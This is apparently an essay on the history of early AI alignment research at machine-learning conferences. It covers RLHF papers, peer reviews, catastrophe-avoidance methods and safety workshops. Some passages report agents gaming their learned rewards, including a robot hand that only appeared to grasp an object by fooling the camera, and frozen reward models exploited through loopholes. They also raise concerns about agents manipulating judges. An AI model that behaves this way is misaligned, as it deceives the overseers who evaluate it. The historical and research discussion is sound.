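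Even sympathetic readers had trouble seeing the purpose of the original game. Speaking to the Future of Life Institute in 2019, Hadfield-Menell described his "incredible difficulty" in explaining it. By then he saw it as a new definition of success for AI. Researchers usually ask how well a machine achieves its given goal, and he wanted them to ask how well the person and the machine do together. He did not consider the game an accurate model of the world, since people's preferences change and they may not know what they want. He also said on AXRP that building today's systems to play such games would not by itself do much to reduce existential risk, and that the games were mainly useful for analysis. His comments largely answer the third reviewer's 2016 question about how realistic the model was.

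## How did learning from human preferences get accepted?

At NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published two alignment papers that used the same Atari games and simulated robots as ordinary reinforcement learning research. The papers contained no theorems. None of their six reviewers complained about toy environments, but three doubted that the work was new or useful. Learning from human preferences later became a standard part of training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

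### Choosing the better of two clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses the problem of training agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily define it. For example, it is hard to write a reward function for scrambling an egg, because the function has to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one will often reward unintended behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a demonstration, which is hard to give when the robot's body is shaped very differently from a human's. In both cases, most people can still tell which of two attempts looks better.

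A person could also reward the agent directly. But these agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and somebody would have to watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues instead trained a neural network, now usually called a reward model, to predict the person's judgements, and let the agent learn from its predictions. Their system does three things at once:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
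2. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers that they can't tell.
3. The reward model adjusts its rewards to fit all the comparisons made so far.

The agent doesn't have to wait for the person, so it can practise for hours between a few minutes of answers.

The reward model gives a reward to every step of a clip, and these add up to a total. If the two totals are S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

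P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

Totals of 3 and 2 give 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or 0.73. Totals of 103 and 102 give the same answer, because only the difference matters. In much the same way, the gap between two players' chess ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

Training penalises the reward model by −log of the probability it gave to the person's choice. In this example the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising answer changes the rewards more. People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the predicted probability for the first clip from 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps every prediction below 95%.

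The system normally trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and averaged their results. It prioritized questions about clips on which the three models disagreed. This was only a rough way to find useful questions, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

The preprint describes the method as a special case of the cooperative game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had presented a year earlier, in which the human's only move is to state a preference. The conference version leaves out this comparison, possibly to save space.

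### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle. They also removed the signals that a life or a game had ended, because an agent could have used them to work out the goal. They could then use the real score to measure how well the agent did.

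Most of the judges were contractors who received a one- or two-sentence description of the task and instructions to pick the clip in which better things happened. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per answer on average. Christiano and colleagues also ran many experiments with a simulated judge, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher real reward.

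On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the real reward. On most tasks, people ranged from half as efficient as the simulated judge to equally efficient. They did clearly better than the simulated judge on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

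The seven Atari games were harder and needed 5,500 human comparisons each. With a simulated judge, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong after 3,300 comparisons. It took longer to reach that level on Seaquest and Qbert, and never reached it on Space Invaders and Breakout, though it still learned a lot. Agents trained by human judges usually did about as well as those trained by the simulated one, or slightly worse. In Qbert, the human-trained agent couldn't finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning because the judges gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, which an agent rarely manages by chance. But each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

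Christiano and colleagues reported in their paper that less than 1% of interactions were labelled, though their abstract on the conference's website gives about 0.1%. The 5,500 comparisons, each of two 25-step clips, covered 275,000 steps, or about 0.5% of the 50 million in an Atari run. At any of these shares, human time was no longer the main obstacle. In the preprint, they estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing about $25.

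The researchers then tried goals for which no reward function existed. The best-known example is a backflip by the one-legged robot, which took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The robot meanwhile practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward function by hand, and got a less elegant flip. Other agents learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and to keep level with the other cars in Enduro after about 1,300. The researchers judged these clips themselves, so the experiments don't show that untrained people could have taught the same behaviour.

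The comparisons had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, because its reward model had captured only half of the goal. The result was extremely long rallies. Comparing whole clips also worked better than comparing single frames, and in the robot tasks comparisons worked better than numerical scores.

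### Was it only scaling up?

NIPS (2017) posted three short reviews of the paper. The most favourable reviewer noted that it had "little theory and no guarantees" but recommended acceptance because the problem was important, the approach interesting and the experiments well done. This reviewer also expected the paper to get a lot of attention.

Another reviewer dismissed the method as a trivial extension of earlier systems to much larger problems, which had posed no major difficulties. The remaining reviewer found the paper interesting, clear and technically sound but "rather incremental", and hesitated to accept it. This reviewer was less enthusiastic if the main advance was using a neural network and moving to Atari games and simulated robots, and named a 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues as similar work.

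The objection about novelty had some merit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning from preferences to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this history and described scaling the idea up as their key contribution. But their experiments cast doubt on the claim that scaling up involved no major difficulties. Earlier researchers had mostly worked on small problems with hand-chosen features. An Atari agent has to learn from the picture on the screen, and it can learn the wrong goal if people stop answering questions too soon. A reader could easily miss these difficulties because the successful version of the method looks simple.

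The hesitant reviewer was also puzzled that, in the robot results, an agent trained on 1,400 comparisons from the simulated judge did slightly better than one trained on the real reward. The comparisons were based only on the real reward and conveyed only part of it, so the reviewer thought the agent trained on them should do strictly worse. The paper suggested that the learned reward might be better shaped, meaning that it gives credit early for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. The reviewer found this unsatisfying and wanted a more rigorous analysis.

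The published version adds only one sentence on the question. It suggests the difference may also come from the scale of the rewards or a training bonus for varied behaviour. If so, the surprising result had little to do with learning from preferences.

The favourable reviewer asked how closely the learned reward matched the real one, and suspected that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks. For example, if two clips of a racing car both earn no points, most people would prefer the one that ends on an open road to the one that ends facing a wall. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) supports this guess, reporting that regret (how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible) fits people's choices better than the clip's total reward does.

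*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret. The network then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and researchers treat this as a reward. An agent can learn well from it because it gives immediate feedback on every action. This may help explain why the method works so well with people, but it can't explain the result that puzzled the hesitant reviewer, because the simulated judge compared total rewards.

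The favourable reviewer had also asked whether the two clips in a pair started from the same situation. The published version has a new footnote explaining that they almost never do.

### Adding demonstrations

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tried to fix two weaknesses of the method. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing, and a person who only chooses between clips gives only a few hundred bits of information an hour. They therefore had the agent first learn to imitate recordings of an expert game tester, then improve through comparisons as before. In some experiments, they also generated comparisons automatically by assuming that the expert's clips were better than the agent's early ones.

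"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" tested agents trained on both demonstrations and human comparisons in nine Atari games, including three in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores. With the full set of 6,800 comparisons, these agents beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough in seven of the nine. In Pong and Enduro they became better than people, which imitation alone could hardly have achieved. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player searches a temple full of traps, comparisons without demonstrations produced no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

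Most of these comparisons came from a simulated judge. When Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors instead, the results were similar in most games, better in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was meant to help, but it created what the researchers called reward pits, in which the agent repeated the same fruitless movements to collect the learned reward.

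In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also marked the agent down for dying, which doesn't lower the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues counted this as a mismatch between the learned reward and the true one. But the contractors presumably did want the agent to stay alive, so it is odd to call this a failure of alignment. The hidden score made the results easy to measure, but researchers could not use it to tell whether an agent did what people wanted when those people disagreed with the score.

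The most important experiment for alignment tested what happens when people stop giving feedback. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. Agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found loopholes that kept raising their predicted reward while their real score collapsed, even though a finished reward model should have made learning easier. In normal training, the judge would see such behaviour in new clips and mark it down. The researchers found no lasting exploitation as long as the comparisons continued, and concluded that continued feedback was effective at preventing the problem in Atari games.

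### Worries about simulated judges

All three reviewers of the 2018 paper thought the combined method worked or had been carefully tested, but two were uneasy about the simulated judge. One reviewer's largest concern was how much the algorithm relied on that judge (NIPS, 2018). Human preferences nearly always did worse than simulated ones in the experiments, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether the contractors were inexperienced or people are bad at this kind of feedback. If people are bad at it, the reviewer wrote, the approach might not be very useful.

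This reviewer also pointed out that a judge who knows the real score may be passing it to the agent in another form. The fair comparison would then be with an agent that had the same demonstrations and could see the score, but the main results in the final version don't include one. The reviewer also wondered whether people's time would be better used to provide more demonstrations. According to a footnote in the final version, agents with half the demonstrations did about as well as agents with all of them, which partly answers this question. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer kept the rating at weak accept.

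Another reviewer asked whether the program was a reasonable stand-in for a person. A program can reliably tell a clip worth 2,000 points from one worth 2,003, which a person watching for two seconds probably can't. After the reply, the reviewer still considered the assumption strong, but decided to give more weight to the quality of the writing and scholarship and raised the score.

The remaining reviewer worried that an agent could exploit loopholes in a wrong reward, collecting a lot of it without learning what the teacher wanted. The reviewer seems to have mistaken the frozen reward models for the normal method. In the final version, the caption to the frozen-model results states that freezing the model departs from the method.

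Two of the other revisions can be traced to one reviewer. The submission said Atari games were difficult enough to "require" a kind of model that includes neural networks. The reviewer cited a paper that had done well with a simpler model, and the final version says only that the games "benefit" from the more complex kind. The reviewer also complained that the citations made research on agents that reward their own curiosity seem to have begun in 2015, and the final version cites work going back to 1995.

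### What the benchmarks bought

Atari games gave these papers a way to check their results, which most alignment research lacked. Ibarz and colleagues chose the games partly because the real score allowed an objective test. A reader who had never thought about alignment could see that an agent without access to the score had still learned to play Pong. The grids in the Berkeley papers also had a true reward, but a reviewer had no way of knowing how hard the task was. Atari's difficulty was familiar because hundreds of researchers had already trained agents on it.

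The papers did not need the best scores to be accepted. Christiano and colleagues aimed to do nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with much less information about the reward, and in several games they fell well short. They claimed that nobody had taught an agent such complex behaviour through human feedback before. This was a very different kind of record from a top benchmark score, but it probably helped the paper get accepted.

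Standard tasks also let reviewers treat the work as ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2017 paper has a brief passage on the danger of AI systems with the wrong objectives, which cites Bostrom and Russell. The six reviews discuss algorithms, baselines and judges, and none mentions safety or alignment.

The work mainly required computing and staff. The main comparisons in the 2018 paper took more than 300 training runs of 50 million steps each, covering nine games, three versions of the method and four amounts of feedback, with three runs of each combination. The submission had apparently described Atari as simple enough for many experiments, and one reviewer replied that this was questionable "unless you're a large industrial research lab". A doctoral student or a small nonprofit could prove a theorem about interruptibility, but would have struggled to produce these results.

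Neither paper tested whether people can oversee a system more capable than they are. Contractors could judge the tasks in a few seconds and were told to consider only events visible in the clip. OpenAI acknowledged that the algorithm was only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looked correct. It also described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to see.

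That solution worked because somebody noticed the trick. With a more capable system, the judges might miss it, and more comparisons would then reward the deception. A simulated judge can't test for this, because its choices are based on the real reward, which the camera angle doesn't affect. Dario Amodei, a co-author of both papers, said in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were limited to very simple environments for now. In a 2018 research agenda, Jan Leike, who also worked on both papers, and his colleagues proposed that trained agents could help people judge harder tasks, but the Atari papers did not try this.

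Reviewers asked whether people are good judges and whether the learned reward matches the real one. None asked the related question of what would happen if an agent understood the task better than its judge. A reviewer of an Atari paper had little reason to ask this, but many alignment researchers had come to the subject because of it.

### From Atari to chatbots

Other researchers in reinforcement learning soon took up the method. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, credits the two papers with making preference learning work with deep neural networks, and calls the saving in human effort drastic. The subject later got its own benchmark, *B-Pref* (2021), which uses the formula from the 2017 paper. In its experiments, the learning algorithm has no information about how its judge is irrational or biased, a difficulty that didn't arise with the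 perfect judges used in the 2017 and 2018 papers.

The method became far more important in training language models. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text, but this alone doesn't make it helpful or polite. There is no game score for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, so they compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly.

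Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the 2017 paper as the main reference for the method and traces the method through experiments with language models in 2019 to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and then to ChatGPT. Reward models still use the same formula as the 2017 paper to turn two scores into a probability. InstructGPT also learned from human demonstrations before comparisons, the same order that Ibarz and colleagues had used for Atari.

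According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues called their work preference-based reinforcement learning, and the newer term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) caught on only in the 2020s. Kaufmann and colleagues also think RLHF played a decisive role in directing language models towards human objectives.

The reviewer who expected a lot of attention was therefore right, and may even have underestimated it. The two who found the 2017 paper trivial or incremental were largely right that the idea was old, but the paper became important anyway. They were reviewing a paper about robots and Atari games, and the language models that made the method famous did not exist yet. The doubt about usefulness in 2018 also now looks mistaken, although human judgement is still a weak point. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether agents will learn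 to exploit their judges' mistakes, or to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

RLHF is also no longer the only important method for this stage of training. Lambert describes it as one part of a larger process that includes distillation and verifiable rewards. In distillation, a model learns from another model's outputs. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. No such check exists when an answer's quality is a matter of judgement, so developers still need some form of preference, and they have the same problem with judges that the reviewers raised in 2018.

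## What happened to papers that were turned down?

Researchers whose alignment paper was rejected by a top conference could revise it and try again, send it to a smaller conference, present it at a workshop, or leave it on arXiv. Rejected papers are hard to trace because most conferences kept rejections private and few researchers publicize theirs. Two papers about preventing disasters while an agent is still learning are easier to trace than most. Both used Atari games, like the papers on human preferences, and neither appeared at the conference it was first submitted to.

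### An agent that forgets its accidents

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Gao and colleagues from the University of California, San Diego, and Microsoft studied agents that repeat disasters they had already learned to avoid. They submitted the paper to ICLR 2017. It is a borderline case of alignment research because it is more about accidents than wrong goals, though its remedy corrects a reward function that leads the agent into danger.

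An agent that keeps a Q-table, like those Orseau and Armstrong studied, can remember a disaster indefinitely, because learning about one situation doesn't change the entries for others. Most interesting tasks have too many situations for a table, so researchers train a neural network, called a deep Q-network, to estimate the values. Learning about one situation can then change the estimates for others. Once the agent has learned to avoid a cliff, its recent experience contains no falls, so the network gradually loses what it learned about them and the agent drifts back to the edge. The title refers to Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who has to roll the same boulder uphill forever.

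Lipton and colleagues built a toy environment called Adventure Seeker to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each step moves the player about 0.01 to the left or right, with random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is greater higher up the hill, but a player who goes past 1 falls off and the game ends. The solution is to go right until the edge is close and then go left. A deep Q-network found this solution quickly, but as training continued it kept switching back to always going right, and the rate of falls settled at a constant level. The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

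The remedy is a second network, the danger model, which estimates how likely a situation is to lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program files the last few situations before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. Every training batch for the danger model draws half its examples from each list, so this model keeps seeing old accidents even when the agent has stopped having them. The Q-network then learns from the target

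r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ d(s′),

which is the usual Q-learning target minus a penalty. Here d(s′) is the estimated danger of the next situation, and λ, the fear factor, sets how much danger counts. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so a 10% danger cost the agent 4 points, as much as it could earn in four steps at the very top of the hill.

The fear radius strongly affected the results. With a short radius in Cart-Pole, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 for an ordinary deep Q-network. Other runs went badly because the danger model signaled danger only five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it. In the good runs, the model gave many situations a danger between 10% and 50%, which gave the agent earlier warning. Lipton and colleagues therefore lengthened the radius to 20 steps. They also had to introduce the penalty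 gradually, because early in training the pole always falls within 20 steps, so every situation looks dangerous.

The method requires little advance knowledge beyond a way to recognise a catastrophe after it happens. Lipton and colleagues compared it to a parent scolding a child for running with a knife, so that the child can learn without stabbing anyone. The comparison makes the method sound a little safer than it is, because the danger model starts untrained and the agent has to have some real accidents before the model is useful.

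### The second version

ICLR cannot have accepted the first version as a conference paper, because a later version was submitted to ICLR 2018. Other researchers generally cite the work as a preprint, so ICLR probably did not accept that version either.

The 2016 version of the paper contained only the two small problems and no theorems. By March 2018, the paper had two theorems and experiments on three Atari games.

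The first theorem limits how much reward the agent loses because of the penalty. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the best policy for the original task spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone. Then an agent that follows the best policy under the penalty earns, on average, at most λε less per step than it could have. This is because the penalty would reduce the original best policy's reward by at most λε per step. The policy that is best under the penalty does at least as well as that under the penalised reward, and its original reward is at least as high as its penalised reward, because the penalty never adds anything.

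How reassuring this is depends on the fear factor, λ. If the best policy spends 1% of its time in danger, the factor of 0.5 that Lipton and colleagues used for Atari lowers the reward by at most 0.005 per step. The factor of 40 they used for Adventure Seeker could lower it by 0.4, a large part of the maximum reward.

The second theorem allows for the fact that the agent has to learn what is dangerous. It relies on a standard result that limits the danger model's average error to

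3200 (V + log(1/δ)) / N,

where N is the number of training examples, V measures how flexible the model is, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. Even with V = 10 and δ = 0.05, it would take about 4.2 million examples to guarantee an error below 0.01, and neural networks are usually far more flexible than that. An appendix adds a term for the agent's own progress. As the agent improves, it visits different situations from those in which the danger model was trained, so the estimates become less reliable. This is a mild form of the problem that the paper set out to solve.

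In the Atari experiments, each lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fearful agents scored higher than ordinary deep Q-networks in all three games. The clearest gain was in Freeway, where a chicken scores only when it gets across a busy road. An ordinary agent exploring at random never scored in the time allowed, but the fearful one learned quickly. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the fearful agent scored more but died about as often as the ordinary one. Lipton and colleagues suggested that it may have found a strategy in which dying was worth the points. This is an awkward result for a method meant to prevent catastrophes, and they acknowledged that it needed more study.

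The tone also changed. In 2016 Lipton and colleagues wrote that "even an infant" could grasp how to solve Adventure Seeker, and admitted that they had results "only on toy models". The 2018 text omits both remarks and adds a passage on how the method differs from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning.

In its 2019 review form, NeurIPS later suggested much the same improvements to authors, such as another dataset and a clearer account of what is new. The paper's authors may have made the additions in response to reviewers, or they may have planned them anyway. If ICLR did reject the paper a second time, theorems and Atari results together were not enough to get it accepted. The theorems are also hard to use in practice, a weakness that a reviewer had complained about in the safe reinforcement learning review that NeurIPS reprinted as a sample.

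### A human with a veto

The other paper, *Trial without Error*, was by Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and his collaborators. They wanted an agent to avoid catastrophes entirely, whereas Lipton and colleagues hoped it would stop repeating them. In Evans's method, a person watches the agent and blocks any catastrophic action before it takes effect. Self-driving cars were already trained this way, with a human ready to take the wheel.

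In his slides *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans labelled one paper a submission to NIPS (now NeurIPS) 2017. The paper appeared the following year at AAMAS, a smaller conference on autonomous agents. Because NeurIPS kept its rejections private, outsiders can't tell whether the conference rejected the paper or the authors withdrew it.

Evans defined a catastrophe as an action that the overseer considers unacceptable under any circumstances. Leaving the road and hitting a pedestrian is a catastrophe, while driving too slowly is only a poor choice. When the agent tries a catastrophic action, the overseer replaces it with a safe one and chooses what reward to give the agent, usually a penalty. The agent learns that the action was bad without anyone getting hurt.

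People are too slow to do this for a whole training run. Evans estimated that a person would need about three years to watch the 100 million frames an agent needs for one Atari game. In the experiments, a person watched for about four hours, and a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. Because it sits between the agent and the world, it can work with any learning algorithm, and researchers can move it from one agent to another.

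The team chose three games and decided what would count as a catastrophe in each:

| Game | Forbidden | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life | Far fewer catastrophes |

In Pong, the Blocker stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone over ten million frames. It also stopped an agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the zone. However, it was somewhat too cautious, and the blocked agent scored slightly lower than one that was penalized but not blocked, though the unblocked agent caused hundreds of catastrophes.

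The comparison also gave independent support to Lipton and colleagues. An agent that only received penalties kept having some catastrophes. To find out why, the team studied how often a blocked agent still tried forbidden actions after it had mastered Pong. With learning switched on, it tried about once in every hundred games, or about eight times if it was made to always choose its preferred action. It never tried when it always chose its preferred action and learning was switched off. The probability it gave to a forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. The agent was evidently forgetting and relearning, as the deep Q-network had done on the hill.

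The amount of human time needed depends mainly on how rare the catastrophes are. The Blocker for Pong learned from 120 labelled catastrophes. The person had to look at about 166 frames to find each one, at 0.8 seconds a frame, so the labelling took a little over four hours. If the agent had already been able to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one frame in 100,000 would have been useful, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

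Some catastrophes also can't be blocked at the last moment. Once a truck is skidding on ice, it is too late to prevent a crash, and in some Atari games an agent can avoid dying only by playing very well from the start. Evans mentioned a "Lipton failure" here, probably meaning that intrinsic fear had trouble in such games. One remedy is to block actions long before they become dangerous, as factory safety rules do.

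Evans compared the method with that of Christiano and colleagues, who also used human judgements to train a network that then replaced the person. In their system the person judges clips afterwards, which is easier because they can look at many clips at once and trace a subtle mistake backwards. But this can only limit the number of catastrophes, since each kind has to happen before anyone can mark it down, whereas a person watching live can prevent the first one. NeurIPS accepted the Christiano paper in 2017. Both papers used Atari games and human overseers, so the familiar games can't fully explain its acceptance. Christiano and colleagues also tested their method on more games and on simulated robots, and they demonstrated a skill, the backflip, that no existing reward function described.

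### Decisions at ICLR

ICLR publishes its decisions on both rejected and accepted papers, so its record allows a fairer comparison than NeurIPS's. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference data, gives the totals in *ICLR 2017 Venue Overview*, *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* and *ICLR 2019 statistics*.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Sent to the workshop track | Rejected | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
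| 2017 | 490 | 198 | 47 | 245 | – |
| 2018 | 1,013 | 337 | 90 | 496 | 60 |
| 2019 | 1,579 | 502 | – | 921 | 160 |

ICLR accepted 40% of submissions in 2017 and about a third in the next two years, a much larger share than NeurIPS did. A rejection from ICLR is therefore slightly stronger evidence about a paper's quality, though most submissions still ended in rejection or withdrawal. In 2019 accepted papers had an average review score of 6.6 out of 10 and rejected ones about 4.7, but ICLR accepted one paper that averaged 3.6 and rejected one that averaged 7.

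ICLR 2019 rejected a safety paper by Avraham Ruderman and colleagues from its main track, according to the list of submissions, scores and decisions in *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2019 OpenReview Data* (shaohua0116, 2018). The paper was on worst-case analysis, which means searching for situations in which an agent does badly instead of averaging its score over typical ones. Ruderman and colleagues found agents that failed to reach the goal even in simple mazes. David Abel had asked for this kind of study of failures after NeurIPS 2017. The paper was still presented at ICLR that spring, as one of three contributed talks at a workshop on safety.

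In the same year, ICLR accepted *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, 2019), a Berkeley paper about side effects, which are unrequested changes that an agent makes to the world. For example, a robot crossing a room might break a vase in the middle if its reward function doesn't mention vases. One solution is to penalise the robot for any impact. But according to Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, such a robot might buy coffee instead of making it, since making coffee affects the water and the coffee machine.

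Shah's idea was that a room contains information about what people want, because people have been living in it. If they didn't care about the vase, somebody would probably have knocked it over. Suppose that a person who doesn't care breaks the vase on one walk in three. The chance that it survives ten walks is then (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. If people care, the vase almost certainly survives, so an intact vase is nearly 60 times more likely. The algorithm does this calculation for whole reward functions. It models how people with a given reward function would have acted in the past, and favours the reward functions that make the world the robot finds more likely.

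A room can also contain evidence of what people want done. Shah found that the algorithm could infer both side effects to avoid and preferences about how things should be organised. He tested it in toy environments, described as "proof-of-concept environments designed to show its properties". So in 2019 ICLR accepted an alignment paper whose main experiments used neither a standard benchmark nor a large simulation. The different outcomes may be because Shah had a new idea that readers can grasp from one example, while intrinsic fear combined a familiar classifier with a familiar penalty. But we can't be sure from two papers reviewed by different people in different years.

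The wider literature on side effects was also split between conferences and preprints. In a talk that February, Krakovna (2019) cited six papers on the problem. ICLR had published two of them, Shah's and one by Eysenbach and colleagues on agents that learn to undo what they have done, and IJCAI had published one by Zhang and colleagues. Krakovna's own paper, listed as an arXiv preprint, measured side effects by how many situations an agent makes harder to reach. A paper by Armstrong and Levinstein on low-impact AI was also on arXiv, and one by Alexander Turner had no venue. All six dealt with much the same problem and conferences accepted three of them, so the topic itself was evidently acceptable to reviewers.

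The most successful safety papers at ICLR in 2019 were about robustness. Hendrycks's benchmark of how well image classifiers recognize blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures had scores of 7, 9 and 9, the third-highest average of all 1,579 submissions. It is apparently the benchmark that Steinhardt wanted in Riedel and Deibel's database. Eight of the 110 highest-rated papers have "robust" or "robustness" in their titles, and ICLR accepted all eight. Shah's paper is not among the 110. After comparing scores with authors' keywords, shaohua0116 half-seriously advised authors to use "theory", "robustness" or "graph neural network" for higher ratings.

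The advice mixes up cause and effect. Adding the word "theory" doesn't make a paper better, and people who work on theory may differ from other authors in many ways. Still, the advice fits the other evidence that reviewers liked theorems and that safety papers did well when they belonged to a field with an established way of measuring progress.

### Workshops

Through 2018, ICLR sent some of the papers it didn't accept to a workshop track. These were 47 of 292 papers in 2017 and 90 of 676 in 2018. In 2019, ICLR replaced the track with workshops on particular topics, including one on safety.

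By then alignment researchers had been running their own workshops for several years. Two in 2016 had the cautious title Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. A one-day workshop at NeurIPS 2017 had a plainer title, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Hadfield-Menell and Steinhardt organised it with David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan. They invited papers on how to build systems that reliably do what their users intend, including work on learning complicated rewards from people, keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and handling users who make mistakes or give incomplete instructions. They also welcomed anything else about value alignment. Main-track reviewers had to fit such papers into an existing subject area, but this workshop was specifically about alignment.

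The best figures come from *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* by Krakovna (2019), who helped organise the Safe Machine Learning workshop at ICLR 2019. About 100 people attended. One of the workshop's main aims was to bring together researchers working on present-day safety problems and those concerned with the long term, but most of the papers came from the first group. Of the 35 accepted papers, only five were about long-term safety or value alignment. Fourteen were about adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a system, and another five were about interpretability. Half of the submissions on near-term problems had been about adversarial examples, so this imbalance was already present in the submissions.

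Alignment researchers were a small minority even at a workshop designed partly for them. Their share of main-track papers must have been small partly because there were so few of them, whatever reviewers thought.

The five alignment papers varied widely. Krueger and colleagues showed that some agents have an incentive to change their task instead of solving it. For example, a robot predicting whether its owner will want coffee could wake her up early to make the answer easier to predict. Ryan Carey tested quantilisation, a method of choosing at random among good options that Everitt and colleagues had studied mathematically. He altered three standard tasks so that the observed reward differed from the true one, and the quantilising agent earned more true reward than either imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning. Vanessa Kosoy presented an algorithm, with a mathematical guarantee, for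 an agent that avoids traps by handing some decisions to an adviser. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's paper contained no algorithm and would have been an unusual submission to ICLR's main track. It proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers.

The fifth paper, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, continued the work on catastrophes. They trained agents in a few small grids and then moved them to new ones. Adding a network that recognised catastrophes and blocked the actions leading to them, much like Evans's Blocker, made the agents safer in the new grids. Training several models and combining their outputs also made the agents safer, though each method reduced performance in a different way.

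Some participants shared the reviewers' doubts about toy environments. One of the workshop's panels recommended testing alignment in more complex worlds, and suggested asking an agent to build something new in Minecraft without touching what was already there. The other panel warned that solutions to near-term problems might not work for long-term ones, even where the problems look alike. A benchmark could therefore satisfy a main-track reviewer without testing what alignment researchers cared about.

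Papers moved between workshops and main tracks in both directions. The cooking-game paper by Carroll and colleagues went from an ICML workshop to the NeurIPS main track, and Ruderman's paper went from a main track to a workshop. Authors could get comments at a workshop and still submit the paper to a conference later.

AAAI, another large conference covering all of AI, and IJCAI also hosted safety workshops. These suited researchers who worked more on planning, logic or ethics than on neural networks. From 2018, AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery also backed a full conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, where computer scientists met philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. It published proceedings, though a machine learning department would usually value a paper there less than one at NeurIPS. Turner's work on side effects, which Krakovna listed without a venue, appeared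 there in 2020 as *Conservative Agency*.

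## Which influential work was never a conference paper, and why?

Eight of the best-known alignment works of 2016 to 2019 never appeared in the main track of NeurIPS, ICML, IJCAI or UAI. They include the main proposals for supervising AI systems more knowledgeable than their supervisors, and the standard account of how a trained network could acquire a goal nobody intended. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a preprint was rejected or never submitted. But the works themselves, and what some authors wrote about publishing, suggest several reasons besides rejection.

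### Lists of open problems

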